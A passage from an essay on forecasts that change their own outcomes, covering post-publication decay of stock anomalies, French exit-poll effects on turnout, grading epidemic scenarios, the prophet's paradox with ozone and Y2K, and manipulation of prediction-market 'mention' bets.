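In Chen and Welch (2026), *What Useful Alphas?*, the median pattern earned 48 cents a month per $100 up to 2005 and 19 cents afterwards, or 7 cents excluding the smallest companies. Chen and Welch attribute the decline to publication and cheaper trading, but do not separate the two effects. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, report that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how far patterns' risk-adjusted performance falls. That is equally consistent with more money being invested in each new pattern and with researchers searching harder and finding more patterns that arose by luck.

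Luck is probably not the main cause, though. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) attributes only about 12 points of a 50% decline to it, because the effect of luck should vanish within months and profits took about ten years to fall by half. In Jacobs and Müller's *Anomalies Across the Globe* (2020), which covers 241 patterns in 39 stock markets, the United States is the only country where profits reliably fell after publication. Investors everywhere can read the journals, so publication can't be enough by itself. They also need a cheap way to act on what they read. I expect publication explains part of the American decline, but the 32% figure comes from a simple subtraction and is much less certain than it looks.

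### A famous investor's warning

An argument from legal scholarship, with no data behind it, is that when a famous investor such as Warren Buffett warns of poor returns, the warning might raise them. Suppose private equity funds, which buy companies that do not trade on the stock market, have put equal sums into four companies that will return 14%, 12%, 8% and 6%, an average of 10%. The investor warns that the funds will do worse than ordinary shares, which return 11%. Clients withdraw half their money, the funds keep only the two best companies, and the average return rises to 13%. The warning looks wrong, although it would have been right if the clients had ignored it.

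The example assumes that funds can tell good companies from bad ones in advance. Clients who sell their stakes may also push down the price of those stakes at first, so the warning may seem to come true before it seems to fail. The investor was still right about the two companies that lost their funding, since both would have returned less than 11%. Testing the argument would require many such warnings and a record of where the money went, but very few investors have a large enough following.

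### Voters who already knew the result

At eight in the evening on the Sunday of a French presidential election, television channels announce an estimate of the result, typically within 0.3 percentage points of each candidate's final share. Until a reform took effect in 2005, polling stations in France's Caribbean and Pacific territories to the west were still open then. In French Polynesia it was nine in the morning. Voters in these territories make up about 1.5% of the electorate, so they nearly always knew who had won. They now vote on the Saturday, before the estimate is announced.

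*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) used the reform to estimate how the forecasts had affected turnout. Its main comparison group is the eastern territories, which have always voted before the mainland result came out.

| Average turnout | 2002 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern territories, which never knew the result | 55% | 64% | +9 points |
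| Western territories, which knew it in 2002 but not in 2007 | 46% | 65% | +19 points |

Turnout rose everywhere in 2007, so the rise in the west alone would overstate the effect. Subtracting the eastern rise from the western one leaves about 10 points using these rounded figures. Morton and colleagues estimate 11 points, with a standard error of 4, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19. Estimates that add the mainland and earlier elections range from 6 to 18.

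Something else may have brought western voters out in 2007. Parliamentary elections offer a check, because the mainland result does not decide who wins a local seat. Turnout in those elections rose by 4 points more in the west than in the east, with a standard error of 5, so Morton and colleagues could not detect an effect. This is somewhat reassuring, but with an error that large, a local surge could still account for much of the 11 points. The 2002 election was also unusual, because the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the second round. Without the first round of that year, the estimate is 9 points and less certain.

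The effect was smaller in 2017, when Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls while French polling stations were still open. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different times of day, in both rounds and in earlier elections, and finds that it fell by 3 to 4 points after the polls were published. The fall may have been smaller because many late voters would not have seen the foreign websites. Turnout fell in both French cases, as it did in the randomised voting game, where lopsided odds kept players from paying to vote.

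### Did the forecasts win votes for the winner?

Morton and colleagues also conclude that voters who knew the result were more likely to back the winner, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect. They measure how the leading candidate's margin in the western territories moved with the margin on the mainland, but don't report a change in the winner's share of the vote. Each extra point of lead on the mainland went with a lead in the west that was 1.2 points larger before the reform and 4 points smaller after it.

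A bandwagon would produce a change in that direction, but so would a preference among western voters for François Hollande over Nicolas Sarkozy. The figures after the reform rest on only four mainland margins, from two rounds in each of two elections. Sarkozy led by 5 to 6 points in 2007, and Hollande led by 1 to 3 in 2012. Such a preference would have given the candidate with the smaller mainland lead the bigger lead in the west, whatever voters knew about the result. The evidence on turnout is far stronger. Even if there was a bandwagon, Morton and colleagues cannot tell whether voters switched to the winner or the winner's existing supporters were keener to turn out.

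A 2011 study by Meredith and Malhotra examined the Democratic and Republican primaries in California, where the state requires voters in some small precincts to vote by post. Voters in those precincts were more likely to vote for candidates who had dropped out before election day, and less likely to vote for Barack Obama, the front-runner. Voters who can wait use what they learn in the meantime, but a candidate's withdrawal is a different kind of news from a forecast that somebody will win.

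The French reform makes a good experiment because the western territories were too small to change the result, so the forecast stayed accurate however their voters reacted. Their size also limits what the experiment can show. If half of France had heard the same announcement before voting, an 11-point fall in turnout that affected one side more than the other could have changed the winner. Many governments avoid this risk by delaying publication. Morton and colleagues cite a survey of 66 countries in which 59 allowed exit polls during an election, but 41 of those banned publication until voting ended.

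### Grading the forecast of an epidemic

Epidemic forecasts can change the outcome far more than that, because people who believe them stay at home. Suppose a disease causes 1,000 cases this week, and weekly cases double each week as long as people behave normally. One forecaster understands this and publicly predicts 16,000 cases in the fourth week from now. Another thinks cases grow by only 19% a week and predicts about 2,000. The public believes the first forecaster and halves its contacts, which stops the growth from the second week onwards.

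| New cases | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Second forecaster | 1,190 | 1,416 | 1,685 | 2,005 |
| What happens | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The second forecaster misunderstood the disease. If the public had believed that forecast and carried on as normal, there would have been 16,000 cases. Judged only by the fourth week, the forecast still looks almost perfect and the first forecaster's looks wrong by a factor of eight, because the final count could be the same for a dangerous disease that people avoided and a mild one that they had no need to avoid.

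The first week's case count is a fair test of an epidemic forecast, because people take several days to fall ill, get tested and appear in the statistics, so most of those cases come from infections that happened before the forecast was published. This is one reason to grade forecasters over short periods. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many American research teams during the pandemic, concentrated on the next one to four weeks. People can still react within four weeks, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. It also makes the forecasts less useful, since two weeks' notice is enough for a hospital to arrange extra staff but not for a government to build a vaccination programme.

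For longer periods, forecasters can offer scenarios, such as 16,000 cases if contacts stay as they are and 2,000 if contacts halve. These are conditional forecasts, like those in the earlier example of officials who order distancing. In December 2020, a sister project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, began publishing projections several months ahead under stated assumptions about factors such as vaccination.

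Scenarios are hard to grade because reality seldom follows any of them exactly. Suppose people cut their contacts by 30%, which neither scenario assumed. An evaluator can rerun the forecaster's model with that figure, which gives cases growing by 40% a week after the first week and reaching about 5,500 in the fourth, and compare the result with the real count. This tests how well the forecaster understood the disease, separately from how well they guessed the public's behavior. The test is fair only if the forecaster fixed the model beforehand and somebody measured contacts directly instead of inferring them from the cases. The Scenario Modeling Hub's assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants of the virus made them inaccurate.

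In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything. The United Kingdom recorded fewer than 100,000 deaths from the disease that year, after a national lockdown. The lower number does not show that the projection was wrong, as some people claim, or that it was right, because the scenario without any response never happened.

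### Credit for a disaster that never came

When people believe a warning and act on it in time, the person who gave it gets less credit later, because nothing happens. The economist Alex Tabarrok named this problem in *The Prophet's Paradox*, a 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. If early testing and quarantine stop a pandemic, people who endured them may doubt that the threat was real and resist the next time. Tabarrok thinks this gives politicians a reason to respond to emergencies rather than prevent them. He quotes the British inquiry into COVID-19, which found that the country's planning had concentrated on the impact of a disease rather than on preventing its spread. The finding fits his argument, although planners could instead have neglected prevention because they thought it impossible.

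A forecaster who was wrong can also claim that the warning prevented the disaster. Someone who predicts a flood that never comes can say that sandbags kept it out. Checking such a claim requires evidence of the danger that does not depend on whether the disaster happened, such as whether the river rose as far as the sandbags.

Tabarrok's example, the ozone layer, passes this test well. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields us from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the gases. The damage had started before the treaty, and in the Antarctic it was worse than the models of the time had predicted. Chlorine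 levels then peaked in the 1990s and began to fall, and the ozone layer stopped thinning. The ozone hole is evidence against the claim, made by one critic of Tabarrok's work, that the warnings were exaggerated. Estimates of how many skin cancers the treaty prevented are less certain, because they depend on models of a world without it.

The year-2000 computer fault is a more mixed case. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the problem had been a hoax.

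The Year 2000 computer problem was real. Engineers could set the clock on a copy of a system forward to 2000 and watch what happened, which tested the forecast without changing the outcome, much as a sealed forecast does. Some faults were also not fixed in time. In early 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

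The evidence for the forecasts of general breakdown is weaker. Italy and Russia spent far less on repairs than the United States or Britain and had little more trouble. The comparison is imperfect, because Italy and Russia relied less on computers and could use software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. But if only a huge repair effort had prevented collapse, countries that made a small one should have suffered visibly. The programmers who warned that unrepaired systems would fail deserve the credit they lose through Tabarrok's paradox, but those who predicted the collapse of power grids and banks are mostly using the sandbag excuse.

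### Bets on what one person will say

One person can be enough to make a forecast fail on some prediction markets, whereas an epidemic forecast fails only after thousands of people react to it. Users of sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents is in effect a public forecast of 20%. In October 2025, users of both sites could bet on which words speakers would say during a quarterly investor call held by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange.

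According to DL News, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, told listeners at the end of the call that he had been "a little distracted" by the prediction market. He then read out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the words were part of an $84,000 betting market.

This is close to the box with two lights, except that Armstrong chose to make the bets on those words win. He could just as easily have avoided the words, and the people who had bet on them would have lost. Knowing more about Coinbase's business would not have helped a trader, because the outcome depended on what Armstrong chose to do after he had seen the price.

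A speaker who also bets can make money at any price. If "yes" costs 20 cents and "no" costs 80 cents, the speaker can buy 1,000 "yes" contracts for $200 and say the word, or buy 1,000 "no" contracts for $800 and avoid it. Either way, the contracts pay $1,000. Such sums are unlikely to tempt the head of a company worth $90 billion, but they might tempt an assistant who writes the speech. Athletes have already done something similar. In 2024 the NBA banned Jontay Porter for life after he left games early so that bets on him to perform poorly would win.

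In March 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees prediction markets in the United States, warned that sports contracts that depend on one person or a small group may be open to manipulation (O'Boyle, 2026, *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk*). In June it proposed rules for judging whether certain contracts are in the public interest (PYMNTS, 2026, *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What’s Allowed on Prediction Markets*).

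In September the CFTC warned prediction market exchanges about bets on whether a person will say certain words, meet somebody or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. Exchanges have to address the higher risk of manipulation before they offer such bets. Randall (2026) adds in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* that the contracts will face closer scrutiny.

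The regulators are right to look at how many people control the outcome. One voter can do almost nothing to win a bet on a presidential election, but a speaker can settle a bet on a word by saying it. Exchanges could forbid speakers to trade on their own words, which would remove the easiest way to profit. That rule would not have stopped Armstrong, who could settle the bets without trading, by reading the list aloud.
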